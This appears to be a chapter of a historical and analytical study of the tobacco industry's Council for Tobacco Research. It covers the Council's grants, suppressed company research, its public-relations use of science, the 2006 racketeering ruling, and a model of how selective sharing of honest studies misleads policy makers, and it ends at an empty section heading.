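Hans Selye, an endocrinologist at the University of Montreal whose fame did not depend on tobacco money, did more than anyone to make stress a medical idea. He argued from experiments on rats that the body responds to many strains in much the same way, and that a prolonged response can cause disease. McAllister remembered the theory as a standard part of the physiology course when he was a graduate student.

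Selye's subject, stress, suited the cigarette companies well. If stress caused heart disease and cancer, smoking might not be to blame, and if smoking relieved stress, it might even do some good. Selye seems to have been a willing partner, since Vice (2017) describes a 1966 memorandum containing his five-point proposal. According to The Rheumatologist, a medical magazine, the companies wanted to present smoking as a scientifically approved diversion that helped people avoid harmful stress, and Selye's writing treated it as acceptable for this purpose. In 1969 a committee of the Canadian parliament invited him to testify. He also received money through the Council as a special project.

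Mark Petticrew, a public health researcher at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, examined Selye's dealings with the industry in a 2011 article. In 2014 he told the American public radio station WRVO that the industry had vetted the content of Selye's papers and agreed their wording, and that its lawyers had suggested points for him to comment on. Sponsors quite often ask to see a draft before publication, but a lawyer who suggests what the scientist should argue is closer to an unnamed co-author.

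McAllister pointed out that Selye published his findings, worked at a reputable institution and had support from federal agencies. Petticrew's charge is about how Selye presented his views, so both accounts could be true. No evidence has emerged that anyone altered his experiments, or that he adopted his views on stress because the companies paid him to. The companies found an eminent scientist whose ideas already helped them, then influenced how he expressed those ideas.

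Selye was already on the list of special projects that the Council gave Congress in 1994, although *The Rheumatologist* dates the exposure of his relationship with the industry to 2002, when an online archive opened the industry's documents to researchers. The list gave titles, names, dates, sums and publications, so a reader could have learned that the companies had paid him, but not what the lawyers had done with his drafts.

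### Sociologists, economists and philosophers

Some of the industry's most useful arguments were not about medicine. The Council funded a conference on why people smoke, held on the island of St Martin in January 1972, as Special Project No. 64. It was an early and fairly open venture into the subject, and the papers were published the next year as a book, *Smoking Behavior*. Its contributors came from Columbia, Harvard, Johns Hopkins and other universities, and the American Cancer Society had paid for some of the research in it. The government listed documents about the conference among the racketeering acts it alleged. McAllister offered the book in reply, and it is hard to see what the companies gained from it that readers could not judge for themselves.

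Later programmes were less open. *Tobacco industry sociological programs to influence public beliefs about smoking* (Landman, Cortese and Glantz, 2008) describes the Social Costs/Social Values project, which multinational tobacco companies ran from 1979 to 1989. By then, opponents of smoking were talking about its costs to society and the danger of secondhand smoke. The companies wanted respected scholars to provide other ways of thinking about cigarettes, and the scholars did so without fully acknowledging their ties to the industry.

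Landman, writing separately about the study, lists philosophers, political scientists, psychologists and sociologists among those paid. They argued that smoking has social benefits and that campaigners against it act out of self-interest. They also argued that cigarette taxes are regressive, taking a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich, and that nobody should apply cost-benefit analysis to smoking.

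Some of these arguments are respectable. A flat tax on each packet weighs more heavily on poor smokers than on rich ones, and many philosophers with no tobacco money have doubted that cost-benefit analysis can put a price on pleasure. Anyone can assess such arguments without a laboratory. But the hidden payments made it seem that more independent people held these views. A legislator who heard similar points from a philosopher and a sociologist would have given them more weight than the same points from a cigarette company.

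After the Surgeon General concluded in 1988 that nicotine is addictive, the industry backed another group, the Associates for Research into the Science of Enjoyment, which promoted the pleasures of smoking alongside those of other legal products. These programmes belonged to the companies rather than the Council, so they are evidence of how the industry used scholars, not of how the Board chose grants.

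### Special projects that found harm

Some special projects produced results unfavorable to the industry. Feinstein at Yale and John Carter at Case Western Reserve University both published research showing that the link between smoking and lung cancer did not come from interviewers biasing patients' answers about smoking, an old objection to such studies. Lars Friberg of the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm analysed the Swedish Twin Registry and reported strong correlations between smoking and both lung cancer and heart disease. John Salvaggio at Tulane found that the lungs of some people with asthma worked significantly worse when they breathed other people's smoke. Between 1979 and 1990 the Surgeon General's reports cited 21 publications from special projects.

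A lawyer could still have had good reasons to approve such studies. If interviewer bias had produced the link between smoking and lung cancer, the case against cigarettes would have been much weaker. Twins share some or all of their genes, so researchers can use them to test whether heredity explains both the smoking and the disease. Evidence for either explanation would have been very valuable in court. The companies risked unfavorable results, and the scientists published what they found.

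These cases are strong evidence against any claim that the lawyers dictated results across the special projects, but much weaker evidence against the claim that lawyers chose the questions. The Selye papers show that lawyers sometimes did more than choose questions, but we cannot tell from one famous recipient how often they did so with the other 68.

### Research contracts and the hamster study

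Most research contracts went to commercial laboratories, which depend on their customers more than a salaried professor with several grants depends on any one funder. Disagreeing with a customer over a result could therefore be riskier for the scientist.

The laboratory Microbiological Associates received most of the contract money, usually put at about $12 million of the roughly $15 million. Its scientists made mice breathe cigarette smoke. They also worked closely with William Benedict, a university scientist with a Council grant, who studied smoke fractions, the parts that chemists separate from smoke to learn which are the most harmful.

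At trial the companies' lawyers asked McAllister about the government's claim that the Council had closed off some areas of research. The government had quoted a December 1977 memorandum by Pepples, of Brown & Williamson, about short-term tests on smoke fractions. McAllister replied that the Council went on paying for Benedict's work on fractions until June 1981. In 1984 the Council published the laboratory's final report on the Council's largest experiment and issued a press release about it. But it had let the contract programme end in the early 1980s, and it never commissioned another study on that scale.

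Freddy Homburger, who ran a research laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, exposed hamsters to cigarette smoke under a Council contract in the early 1970s. Some of the animals developed growths in the larynx that he considered cancerous. By his later account, Robert Hockett and a lawyer visited him before he published, pressed him not to use the word "cancer", and made clear that his funding was at stake. His paper appeared in 1974 and described the growths as "microinvasive cancer".

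This is mainly Homburger's recollection, and he had lost the Council's support by the time he gave it. Even by his account, the Council did not stop the paper. Its influence came from its power to refuse the next contract without giving a reason. A scientist who expects to need more money may soften a conclusion without being told to, and readers of the published article cannot tell.

### The companies' own laboratories

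The strongest accounts of companies stopping research come from their own laboratories. R.J. Reynolds closed its biological research laboratory in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, in 1970 and dismissed the staff, who had been studying the effects of smoke on animals. One of them, Joseph Bumgarner, later said that company lawyers had collected the researchers' notebooks. The closure alone would prove little, since companies close laboratories for many ordinary reasons, but cost is a less likely explanation for lawyers collecting scientific notebooks.

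The US Department of Justice alleged in its proposed findings that the companies had a "Gentlemen's Agreement" not to do this kind of biological research on smoking in their own laboratories. A company that relied on the Council for its public commitment to research would then have had a reason to avoid parallel work that might contradict its public position. The closure at Reynolds is consistent with the government's theory but does not prove it.

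Victor DeNoble, a psychologist, joined Philip Morris in 1980 and studied nicotine in rats. His rats learned to press a lever for doses of the drug, a standard laboratory test of whether a substance might be addictive. In April 1994 he told a House subcommittee that the company had made him withdraw a paper that a scientific journal had accepted, and that it had closed his laboratory in 1984. For the ten years before he testified, the companies could say publicly that nobody had shown nicotine to be addictive, without the public knowing about his work.

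Withdrawing an accepted paper is suppression, whatever the motive for the closure. The Justice Department made a similar charge against six companies and the Council over evidence on nicotine. Kessler found that the companies had suppressed, concealed and terminated research (quoted in the legal blog Blackstone Today, 2009). But the DeNoble and Reynolds episodes happened in company laboratories, where the employer owned the results and the scientists were employees without the freedom of a university grantee.

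### The 1986 memorandum

On 17 February 1986 J.K. Wells, corporate counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote a memorandum about scientific information from abroad. Brown & Williamson was an American company in the British American Tobacco group, which had affiliates in several countries. People suing Brown & Williamson could demand the scientific reports in its files, including copies of research done overseas. Its lawyers had therefore devised ways to screen reports from affiliates so that they could claim legal privilege over them.

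Wells saw that screening would not be enough. According to Bero, who quotes the memorandum, Wells wrote that the only way to keep useful information from being found at Brown & Williamson was for British American Tobacco to hire good lawyers and "cease producing information in Canada, Germany, Brazil and other places" that would help plaintiffs. Lawyers also use "producing" to mean handing documents to an opponent, but the list of countries suggests he meant doing the research or writing it up.

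If that reading is right, the advice did more damage to science than hiding a report would have, because a hidden report can turn up later, as many tobacco documents did, but a study that was never done leaves no results to find. Wells's memorandum shows what one company's lawyer recommended, not whether the foreign laboratories obeyed, and it has no bearing on the Council's grantees.

The court did rule on the destruction of evidence at another company, Philip Morris. According to the US Department of Justice's summary of the case, in July 2004 the judge partly granted the government's request for sanctions and found violations by eleven executives and officers "at the highest corporate level". The ruling concerned the handling of evidence in the lawsuit, not the suppression of research.

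### What the grantees could publish

The Council's answer to the charge of suppression is strongest for its grants. According to McAllister, grantees were free to publish, and citations of their work support him. The 1964 Surgeon General's report cited 38 publications by Council-funded scientists. It also acknowledged a large Council-funded survey of tobacco research as "a basic reference source." Later reports, up to 1994, cited Council-funded articles about 450 times.

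In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration cited 114 publications by Council-funded researchers to support its argument that it could regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering a drug. The companies did not want the agency to win that argument. If the Council was screening its grantees' papers to hold back findings about nicotine or disease, it did so very poorly.

McAllister made most of these counts by matching titles cited in government reports with titles in the Council's annual reports. The matches show that officials found the articles useful, but not how many of the articles reported harm from smoking. An article on the structure of the lung, for example, could be useful to the Surgeon General even if it didn't cover cigarettes.

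The freedom to publish also mattered less because few grantees studied smoking directly. In 1994 James Glenn, then head of the Council, told a House subcommittee that no more than 10 per cent of its grants had anything to do with smoking or tobacco. McAllister explained that Glenn meant experiments with smoke or its constituents and studies comparing smokers with nonsmokers, and that scientists had done most of that work decades earlier. Even by that definition, the great majority of grantees were doing work that was unlikely to produce a finding about cigarettes that a company would want to hold back.

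## How the research was used to reassure the public, and what the courts found

The Council's grants seldom produced a finding about cigarettes, but the companies could publicise the grants. People who hear that an industry is spending millions to find out whether its product causes disease tend to assume that nobody knows yet. PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science* quotes Brandt's 2007 book, which argues that by sponsoring medical research, the industry implied that the existing studies were inadequate.

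### Spending as a message

The Council began to publicise doubt before it had any results of its own. In 1954 it sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet, *A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy*, which quoted doctors and scientists who questioned the link between smoking and cancer. It followed this with press releases and newsletters, and sent its annual reports to science writers as well as medical schools. The first industry-sponsored book came out in 1960, and its press coverage pleased the companies, according to *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes*.

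The companies and the Tobacco Institute also used the research in their own publicity. In 1958 the Institute told the press that the industry was "contributing millions through unbiased scientific research facilities to find the truth". In 1976 R.J. Reynolds wrote back to someone whose father had lung cancer, denying any responsibility and mentioning the research that it and others in the industry had supported for many years. In 1990, 26 years after the Surgeon General first reported on the harm from smoking, the company told the principal of an elementary school in upstate New York that scientists did not know what caused the diseases associated with smoking. It described the Council as a sincere attempt to find out what harm smoking might do, and encouraged him to share this with his fifth-grade students.

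These statements were mostly accurate about money, but a reader would naturally suppose that the scientists were studying smoking. When Cummings and colleagues surveyed the Council's grantees, only about one in six said their research had anything to do with understanding the relationship between smoking and health.

### The case for more research

Clarence Cook Little argued in a speech to a cancer association in Rochester, New York, on 28 April 1960 that the question of whether smoking causes lung cancer should stay open. The Council printed the speech as *A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory* and offered copies to anyone who asked. Little began by citing the $3.5 million the Council had granted to independent scientists over six years. He said he had not come to convince anyone about the effects of tobacco, but to explain why many scientists thought the causes of lung cancer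 were still unknown and why treating the question as settled would harm medical research.

Little then pointed out conflicts in the evidence. Some studies found that smokers ran no greater risk of lung cancer than non-smokers, while others found a risk up to 36 times as high. Americans smoked 30 per cent more cigarettes per head than the British but had less than half the lung cancer death rate of England and Wales. A British study of doctors had found slightly less lung cancer among smokers who inhaled than among those who did not. Animals that breathed smoke had not developed lung cancer. He said several other possible causes deserved study, including poor diet, stress, earlier lung infections and air pollution.

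Some of these were real puzzles in 1960, especially the result on inhaling. But much of the conflict was over how much harm smoking did, and Little presented it as a reason to doubt that smoking did any harm. If one study finds that smokers have five times the normal risk and another finds nine, both give people a good reason not to smoke. The comparison with Britain was also weak, because lung cancer takes decades to develop, so a country's death rate reflects how its people smoked a generation earlier. Little knew this argument and mocked the varying estimates of the delay as "a great statistical convenience". He also thought that the gap between men's and women's death rates should have been narrowing if smoking were to blame, because more women had by then smoked for 20 or 30 years. The gap did narrow later, and by the late 1980s lung cancer was killing more American women than breast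 cancer.

Little complained that campaigners against smoking presented only the evidence that suited them, which he called "neither scientific nor honest". Presenting evidence from both sides was a fair standard, but he spent most of his own speech on objections to the smoking theory.

It is hard to see what evidence would have satisfied him. In a 1957 magazine article he had written that the industry would support research until "direct experimental evidence" proved or disproved the charges, but nobody could ethically run that experiment on people. According to one account of his testimony in a 1960 lawsuit, he refused to support animal experiments because he thought they were relevant only to animals, although the Council did pay for some. Yet in Rochester he counted the negative animal experiments in tobacco's favour. If he held all these views at once, he could have counted some results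 in favour of cigarettes but none as proof that they were harmful.

The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* argues that this approach spread well beyond the industry, and that governments, universities and health charities became addicted to money for endless research when they should have acted. That seems too sweeping, since government and charity money also paid for studies that settled the question. But scientists who disliked the cigarette companies had their own reasons to agree that more research was needed.

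Some people in the industry wrote frankly about the purpose of the research. In 1970 the research director of Philip Morris wrote that the industry was interested in evidence "which we believe denies the allegation that cigarette smoking causes disease". Bero quotes an April 1978 memorandum in which Ernest Pepples, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, told his chairman that the Council had begun as a public relations effort. He added that its research had also fulfilled a legal responsibility, and that some people now wanted it to provide quick replies to anti-smoking groups. These are two men's opinions, but they match what Hill and Knowlton's staff and the company presidents had written in 1953.

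### What the Council told its members

*The state of knowledge regarding tobacco harm, 1920-1964* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2006) used once-confidential industry documents to compare the Council's reviews of epidemiology, the study of patterns of disease in populations, with those of the US Public Health Service and related groups. It found that the Council had covered much the same evidence, reasonably completely and without bias. From 1956 the Council sent its members summaries of new studies within an average of 2.3 months of publication. These findings make it less likely that the companies believed their own publicity because the Council's staff had read only the studies that suited them.

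In *Public Relations, Science, and Tobacco Harm*, Forster, Bowden and colleagues assessed the same operation with techniques from health services research, which studies how well medical care works. They also found it reasonably comprehensive, responsive and unbiased.

This finding counts against any claim that everything the Council did was a sham, because its staff read the literature promptly and fairly. But its public statements about the evidence differed significantly from those of the Public Health Service, even though both had reviewed similar studies. The companies cannot excuse those statements by claiming ignorance, because they were paying for an accurate account of the evidence.

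The remaining defence is that honest people could read the same studies and disagree. Some did in the 1950s, and *Co-operation and conflict in the management of a health scare* (Bowden, Forster and Walsh, 2007) treats it as a serious question whether a legitimate controversy lasted until the mid-1960s. Even so, the companies had heard how lopsided expert opinion was. A British American Tobacco scientist who visited leading researchers in the United States and Canada in 1958 reported that all but one believed smoking caused lung cancer.

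The companies also held evidence that they did not publish. In 1955 the broadcaster Edward R. Murrow asked Little what would happen if research revealed a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes. Little promised to make it public immediately and as widely as possible. In 1962 Alan Rodgman, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, recorded that his department had left much of its data on cigarette smoke unpublished because the data concerned compounds that cause or promote cancer, or material that the company might patent. Little had spoken only for the Council, and there is no sign that he knew about Rodgman's work. But members of the public who heard the interview would have thought his promise covered whatever the industry found.

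### Secondhand smoke

In the 1970s and 1980s researchers began to publish evidence that cigarette smoke also harms non-smokers who breathe it. This was a new threat to the companies because governments and employers could restrict smoking in workplaces, restaurants and aircraft to protect non-smokers, and people would then smoke less. The companies also could not argue that a waiter or a child had chosen the risk.

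The tobacco companies responded much as they had in 1954. In 1978 the polling firm Roper advised the Tobacco Institute that the long-term remedy was to develop and publicise credible medical evidence that passive smoking did not harm non-smokers, though no one had yet done the research. Ten years later, Philip Morris proposed teams of scientists in key countries. A coordinating scientist and American lawyers would organise each team to review the literature or carry out new studies. Bero quotes notes from an industry meeting in London on 17 February 1988 that give the purpose as "to keep the controversy alive". The wording may be the note-taker's own, but *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship*, a study of the company's dealings with a research institute in Bangkok, describes the same plan as Philip Morris's "global strategy".

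It was harder to establish whether other people's smoke causes lung cancer than whether smoking does. A large European study published in 1998 found that the risk of lung cancer was 16 per cent higher for non-smokers married to smokers and 17 per cent higher for non-smokers who breathed smoke at work. Small errors can create or hide an effect of that size, though they could hardly explain a tenfold risk among heavy smokers. The industry could therefore point to a real problem of method.

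It stressed the error of misclassification. Some people who tell researchers they have never smoked are lying or have forgotten. Smokers tend to marry smokers, so these misclassified people are more common among the "non-smokers" with smoking spouses. Their extra cancers would then appear to be caused by secondhand smoke. The industry used this argument against Takeshi Hirayama's influential 1981 Japanese study, which had linked secondhand smoke with lung cancer.

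The tobacco industry also paid for a study to support its argument about misclassification. According to Bero, the law firm Covington and Burling managed the project in Japan, a tobacco company scientist supervised it, and the Japanese investigators made it look like a local university study. When the results came out in 1995, the only named author was Lee, an industry consultant. He acknowledged money from several tobacco companies but left out the roles of the lawyers and the company scientist. Yano, one of the Japanese investigators, had not known that Lee had published the study. In 2005 he reported that Lee had excluded data that did not support misclassification, and that the full data changed the conclusion. Misclassification was a sound objection, but the study's answer to it was misleading, and other scientists could correct it only because Yano had kept the original data.

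Philip Morris had more control over a laboratory it bought in Germany in 1970. Ragnar Rylander, a Swedish university professor, coordinated its work and sent the findings to executives in the United States, who decided what to publish. They did not release studies indicating that smoke from a cigarette's burning tip is more toxic than the smoke the smoker inhales. The studies they did publish included one suggesting a link between green tea and lung cancer. In 2004 a University of Geneva commission concluded that Rylander had acted as a sponsored agent of the industry when he directed research at the laboratory and testified as an expert.

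The companies needed publications that they could cite, and symposia, which are scientific meetings with published proceedings, were a convenient source. Bero and her colleagues found reports of 11 symposia on passive smoking between 1965 and 1993. None had peer review, and the tobacco industry sponsored six of them. The researchers compared the 297 articles from the 11 meetings with a random sample of 100 articles on passive smoking from scientific journals:

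| | Symposium articles | Journal articles |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed earlier research | 41% | 10% |
| Agreed with the industry that tobacco is not harmful | 46% | 20% |
| Assessed health effects | 22% | 49% |
| Disclosed the source of funding | 22% | 60% |
| Had an author affiliated with the industry | 35% | 6% |

These figures mix sponsored and unsponsored meetings, so they do not measure how tobacco money affected the articles, but they do show why symposia were useful to the industry. A lobbyist could cite the proceedings to a legislator as if they were ordinary scientific papers, and few of the articles revealed who had paid.

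When the US Environmental Protection Agency drafted a report classing secondhand smoke as a cause of cancer in people, the industry attacked its choice of studies and its statistics. The agency accepted the valid points, and Bero thinks they improved the report. But the volume of comments probably delayed it, and in 1998 the tobacco side successfully challenged the report in court on procedural grounds. The Council played a smaller part in this campaign because three companies had set up the Center for Indoor Air Research for it in 1988.

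### What smokers came to believe

In January 1954, the month of the "Frank Statement", 41 per cent of Americans told Gallup that cigarette smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. In September 1999, 92 per cent did, so if the industry hoped to keep the public from believing in the link permanently, it failed.

A smoker can accept that cigarettes cause cancer and still misjudge the danger. In a study that R.J. Reynolds sponsored in 1970, 68 per cent of smokers answered either "true" or "don't know" to the statement that smoking in moderation is safe. In 1977 the psychologist Martin Fishbein told the Federal Trade Commission that almost half of current smokers had not fully accepted that smoking is dangerous. In a 1995 national survey, 30 to 40 per cent of smokers did not recognise that they had a higher than average risk of heart disease and cancer. In 2001 nearly 60 per cent of smokers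 agreed that cigarette companies still did not believe smoking could cause cancer. The 2001 figure comes closest to measuring whether the public had taken in the industry's message, although smokers who knew the companies' position did not necessarily share it.

These polls can't show how much of the misunderstanding came from the Council, because nobody can observe what Americans would have believed without it. Throughout the period, the companies also advertised filters and low-tar brands, which reassured smokers much more directly than annual reports sent to medical libraries. Addicted smokers had their own reasons to accept reassurance, and many who fully understood the danger couldn't stop. The industry also had political allies in Washington who would have resisted regulation anyway. The Council probably helped make the companies' denials respectable, but nobody has measured how much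 it contributed.

In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, said that for nearly twenty years the industry's strategy had been to create doubt about the health charge without actually denying it, defend people's right to smoke, and encourage objective research as the only way to settle the question. He thought the strategy had worked in lawsuits and politics but was failing with the public. He may have exaggerated the failure, since he was arguing for a new publicity plan, but his account fits the polls. The companies could keep winning even as most Americans came to believe that smoking caused cancer, because only a few people in a courtroom or a legislative committee had to remain unsure.

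### The settlements and the racketeering case

The Council closed in 1998 under settlements of lawsuits over the cost of treating people made ill by smoking. Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield settled first. Later that year, the attorneys general of 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, which also dissolved the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. Because both were settlements, neither agreement decided whether the Council had deceived anyone.

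The federal government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a 1970 law that Congress had written with organised crime in mind. The government had to show that the companies had formed an enterprise with a common purpose and had run it through a pattern of crimes. The alleged crimes were mail and wire fraud, which means using the post or electronic communications in a scheme to deceive people out of money or property. After a nine-month trial without a jury, Judge Kessler ruled on 17 August 2006 in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages. She found "overwhelming evidence" that the industry had broken the law, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* entered judgment for the government on two counts, racketeering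 and conspiracy to commit it.

The Council mattered to the case partly because it connected the companies. The government had to prove that rival manufacturers, which do not normally share a message, had acted together over decades. The Department of Justice's *Proof Brief for the United States of America*, written for the appeal, lists the creation of purportedly independent research among the ways the companies kept their joint scheme organised, alongside the policing of a "united front". It also groups Kessler's findings on the industry's "biased science" with her findings on what the companies knew and what they told smokers.

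Besides claiming to have kept the 1954 promises, the companies argued in the *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* that the government had not proved that they intended to cheat consumers of money when they made those promises. They also argued that their statements about research were not material, meaning that the statements had not mattered to anyone's decision to buy cigarettes. Finally, they said that the alleged frauds had ended long ago and that the 1998 agreement already prohibited such conduct.

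For forty years the companies kept mentioning the research to worried customers, most likely because they thought it reassured them. This weakens their argument about materiality. The argument still had some merit, since few people can have chosen cigarettes because of a research grant.

### Why sound studies were no defence

Much of McAllister's testimony concerned the quality of the research, and Kessler could have accepted almost all of it and still found fraud, because a fraud case depends on what the companies told people to get their money. They had said that they would put people's health above every other consideration, that an independent body was trying to find out whether smoking was harmful, and that the question was still open. A well-run study of growth factors does not make any of those statements true. It might even make the fraud more effective, because a customer who checked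 would find respectable scientists doing respectable work.

The case depended on the difference between what the companies promised and what they funded. If they had announced in 1954 that they would fund basic biology at American universities, without mentioning cigarettes, the same 1,335 grants would have been ordinary corporate philanthropy. Instead, they promised to investigate their own product. They then cited the programme's continued existence as evidence that the investigation was unfinished, while their lawyers and executives knew much more than they told the public.

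This also explains why grantees' freedom to publish did so little to help the companies in court. A grantee could publish anything about his own project, but he could not control how the Tobacco Institute described the whole programme in a press release.

### Remedies and the appeal

Kessler had little power to make the companies pay. An appeals court had ruled in 2005 that the government could not use this law to take back past profits. The government then asked for a 25-year, $130 billion programme to help people stop smoking, and later cut its demands to $14.5 billion. Kessler did not order that either. FindLaw's *A Judge Accepts a Claim Paralleling the Mafia and the Tobacco Industry* says her solution was to shame the companies, since she could not punish them.

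Kessler banned descriptions such as "light" and "low tar", and ordered the companies to give the court detailed marketing data for ten years. They also had to publish corrective statements on cigarette packs, on their websites, on prime-time television and in full-page newspaper advertisements. CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks* reports that the television commercials were to run at least once a week for a year, and that the newspaper advertisements were to appear in 35 dailies. She exempted the Liggett Group from these remedies.

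Her ban on re-creating the Council, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research covered their function as well as their form. If it had covered only form, the companies could easily have avoided it by setting up a new body with a different name and board. But function is harder to define. Any company may still pay for research, so a court would have to judge whether a new programme was doing the Council's old job.

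All the main companies except Liggett appealed, and so did the Council, eight years after its dissolution. According to later rulings collected by the legal database vLex, the appeals court upheld the central finding of racketeering in 2009 but set aside some parts of the judgment. The injunction against false or misleading statements about cigarettes remained. The two sides then argued over the wording of the corrective statements. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Filings by Government and Public Health Intervenors* lists briefs on this from as late as October 2012.

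The statements appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017, more than eleven years after Kessler ordered them. They covered the diseases that smoking causes, addiction, low-tar cigarettes, the design of cigarettes to deliver nicotine, and secondhand smoke. None of them mentioned the Council or its promise of independent research.

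## A model of how true results can mislead

Kessler's ruling left open whether sound studies alone can lead a careful reader to a false conclusion. This is hard to answer from the history of cigarettes, because nobody can observe what people would have believed without the industry's campaign. The philosophers of science Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner therefore built a computer model of scientists, policy makers and a propagandist in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018). They could remove the propagandist, run the model again and compare what the policy makers came to believe.

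### Two actions and three kinds of people

The model has two actions, A and B, which might be two treatments for the same illness. Everyone knows that A succeeds half the time. B succeeds with probability 0.5 + e, where e is a small positive number, but the scientists know only that B is either better or worse than A by e. For cigarettes, "B is better" corresponds to "smoking is harmful", the true claim that the industry wanted people to doubt.

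Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, those who think B is probably better try it n times, and the rest use A. Those who use A learn nothing new from doing so, since everyone already knows how often it succeeds. Scientists share their results either with two neighbours in a ring or with everyone, then revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence. A run ends when every scientist is more than 99 per cent sure that B is better or when all of them favour A.

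The policy makers do no experiments. They start out sceptical of B, listen to some of the scientists, and revise their beliefs in the same way the scientists do. The propagandist, who wants them to choose A, sees every scientist's results and talks to every policy maker, but never invents or alters a result.

### How one study changes a belief

Suppose a scientist tries B n times and it succeeds k times. If B is the better action, the probability of that run of successes and failures is (0.5 + e)^k × (0.5 − e)^(n − k). If B is the worse action, the two brackets change places. Under Bayes' rule, a reader multiplies the odds that B is better by the first probability divided by the second, which simplifies to:

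((0.5 + e) / (0.5 − e))^(2k − n)

The exponent, 2k − n, is the number of successes minus the number of failures. If e is 0.1, B succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the fraction is 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. A study with six successes in ten trials then multiplies the odds by 1.5^2, or 2.25, and one with four successes divides them by 2.25. Someone who began at even odds would be 69 per cent sure of B after reading only the first study, or 31 per cent sure after reading only the second. Five successes would leave the odds unchanged.

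B is better, but chance will make some studies favour A. A scientist who tries B ten times will see four or fewer successes about 17 per cent of the time. With 100 trials, 49 or fewer successes come up less than 2 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that scientists run 1,000 trials of B in all, either as 100 small studies or as 10 larger ones. The table shows what two readers would believe if both began at even odds:

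| | 100 studies of 10 trials | 10 studies of 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given study favours A | 17% | 1.7% |
| Average number of studies favouring A | 17 | 0.17 |
| Belief of someone who sees every study | Practically certain of B | Practically certain of B |
| Belief of someone who sees only studies favouring A | More than 100 million to 1 against B | Usually unchanged, because there is nothing to see |

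The size of the studies makes no difference to the reader who sees every result. B succeeds about 600 times and fails about 400 times either way, so the odds grow by a factor of about 1.5^200, a number with 36 digits.

Study size matters a great deal to a reader who sees only the studies that favour A. The 17 misleading small studies have about 3.6 successes each, so each one divides the odds on B by about three. Together they leave the reader almost certain of something false, although every study was honest and the reader calculated correctly. If scientists run ten larger studies instead, the chance that even one favours A is about one in six. A misleading study of that size typically divides the odds by about five, but such studies are too rare to mislead the reader as much overall.

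### Passing on other people's results

Selective sharing means publicising only those independent findings that favour one side. Weatherall and colleagues' example is the Council's 1954 pamphlet of sceptical opinion. In each round of their model, the propagandist passes on to the policy makers every scientist's result that favours A. The policy makers also hear directly from some of the scientists, whose results favour B on average, so the two sources tend to influence them in opposite directions.

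In the worked example, an average study of ten trials has six successes and four failures, which adds two to the exponent. Among 100 ten-trial studies, the misleading ones together subtract about 47, so a policy maker has to hear directly from about 24 of the 100 scientists to offset them. If B succeeds only 55 per cent of the time, misleading results are more common and the average study adds less to the exponent, so the number rises to about 79.

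The same pattern appeared under a wide range of conditions. Weatherall and colleagues simulated groups of 4 to 50 scientists running studies of 1 to 1,000 trials, and averaged 1,000 runs for each set of conditions. They measured what policy makers believed by the time the scientists had correctly agreed on B. The policy makers lagged only slightly behind the scientists when there was no propagandist, but with one they often became nearly certain that A was better, even as the scientists became nearly certain of the opposite.

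Policy makers were harder to mislead when they listened to more of the scientists, when B was much better than A, and when each study was large. In one set of runs, the scientists shared 100 trials in each round. It hardly mattered whether two scientists ran 50 trials each or ten ran ten each, unless there was a propagandist, in which case the policy makers did worse as the studies became smaller. How large a study needs to be depends on the size of the effect. If B succeeded 50.1 per cent of the time, a study of 1,000 trials would still favour A about 46 per cent of the time.

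A larger scientific community did not necessarily help. Suppose a policy maker has time to listen to ten scientists, who run ten trials each with e at 0.1. If the field has 30 scientists, the results from those ten outweigh the misleading results from all 30. If it has 60, the propagandist has twice as many misleading results to pass on, and these outweigh the ten scientists' results, even though the field has produced twice as much good evidence.

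Weatherall and colleagues also found that long scientific debates can harm the public. When the propagandist is winning, every extra round of debate provides more misleading results to pass on. Earlier work by the philosopher Kevin Zollman had found that scientists who share results less freely take longer to agree but are more likely to agree on the truth, because they don't all abandon a good idea after one run of bad luck.

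### Paying for the studies

In the second version of the model, called biased production, the propagandist funds many studies of B, runs them exactly as an honest scientist would, and publishes only those that favour A. The propagandist did better with more money, because more studies produce more results that favour A by chance. A larger scientific community now helped the policy makers, because the propagandist could no longer select from the scientists' results.

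For a fixed budget, the propagandist's best plan was always to run the smallest possible studies. At the extreme, the propagandist could run 1,000 studies of one trial each. With e at 0.1, B would fail in about 400 of them, and publishing only those 400 would make it seem that B never works. If all 1,000 trials went into one study, the chance that it would favour A would be less than one in a billion. Nobody would take a study of one trial seriously, so in practice a propagandist would do best to run the smallest studies that readers will accept.

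Weatherall and colleagues found that selectively sharing other scientists' results often worked better for a company than paying for its own, particularly when many scientists were working on a difficult problem with small studies. Such a community produces many misleading results without the company's help, and the company can quote them for free. The company also avoids the risk that its own studies will produce unfavorable results, or that readers will ignore them because of who paid.

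Biased production is hard to detect because outsiders rarely know how many studies a company has run. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Facebook, whose employees published a study reporting a substantial fall in hate speech after the platform banned several key accounts at once. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no published study by Facebook of a measure that had failed, so an outsider could not tell whether the ban was the company's first attempt or the first that seemed to work.

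### Even-handed reporting

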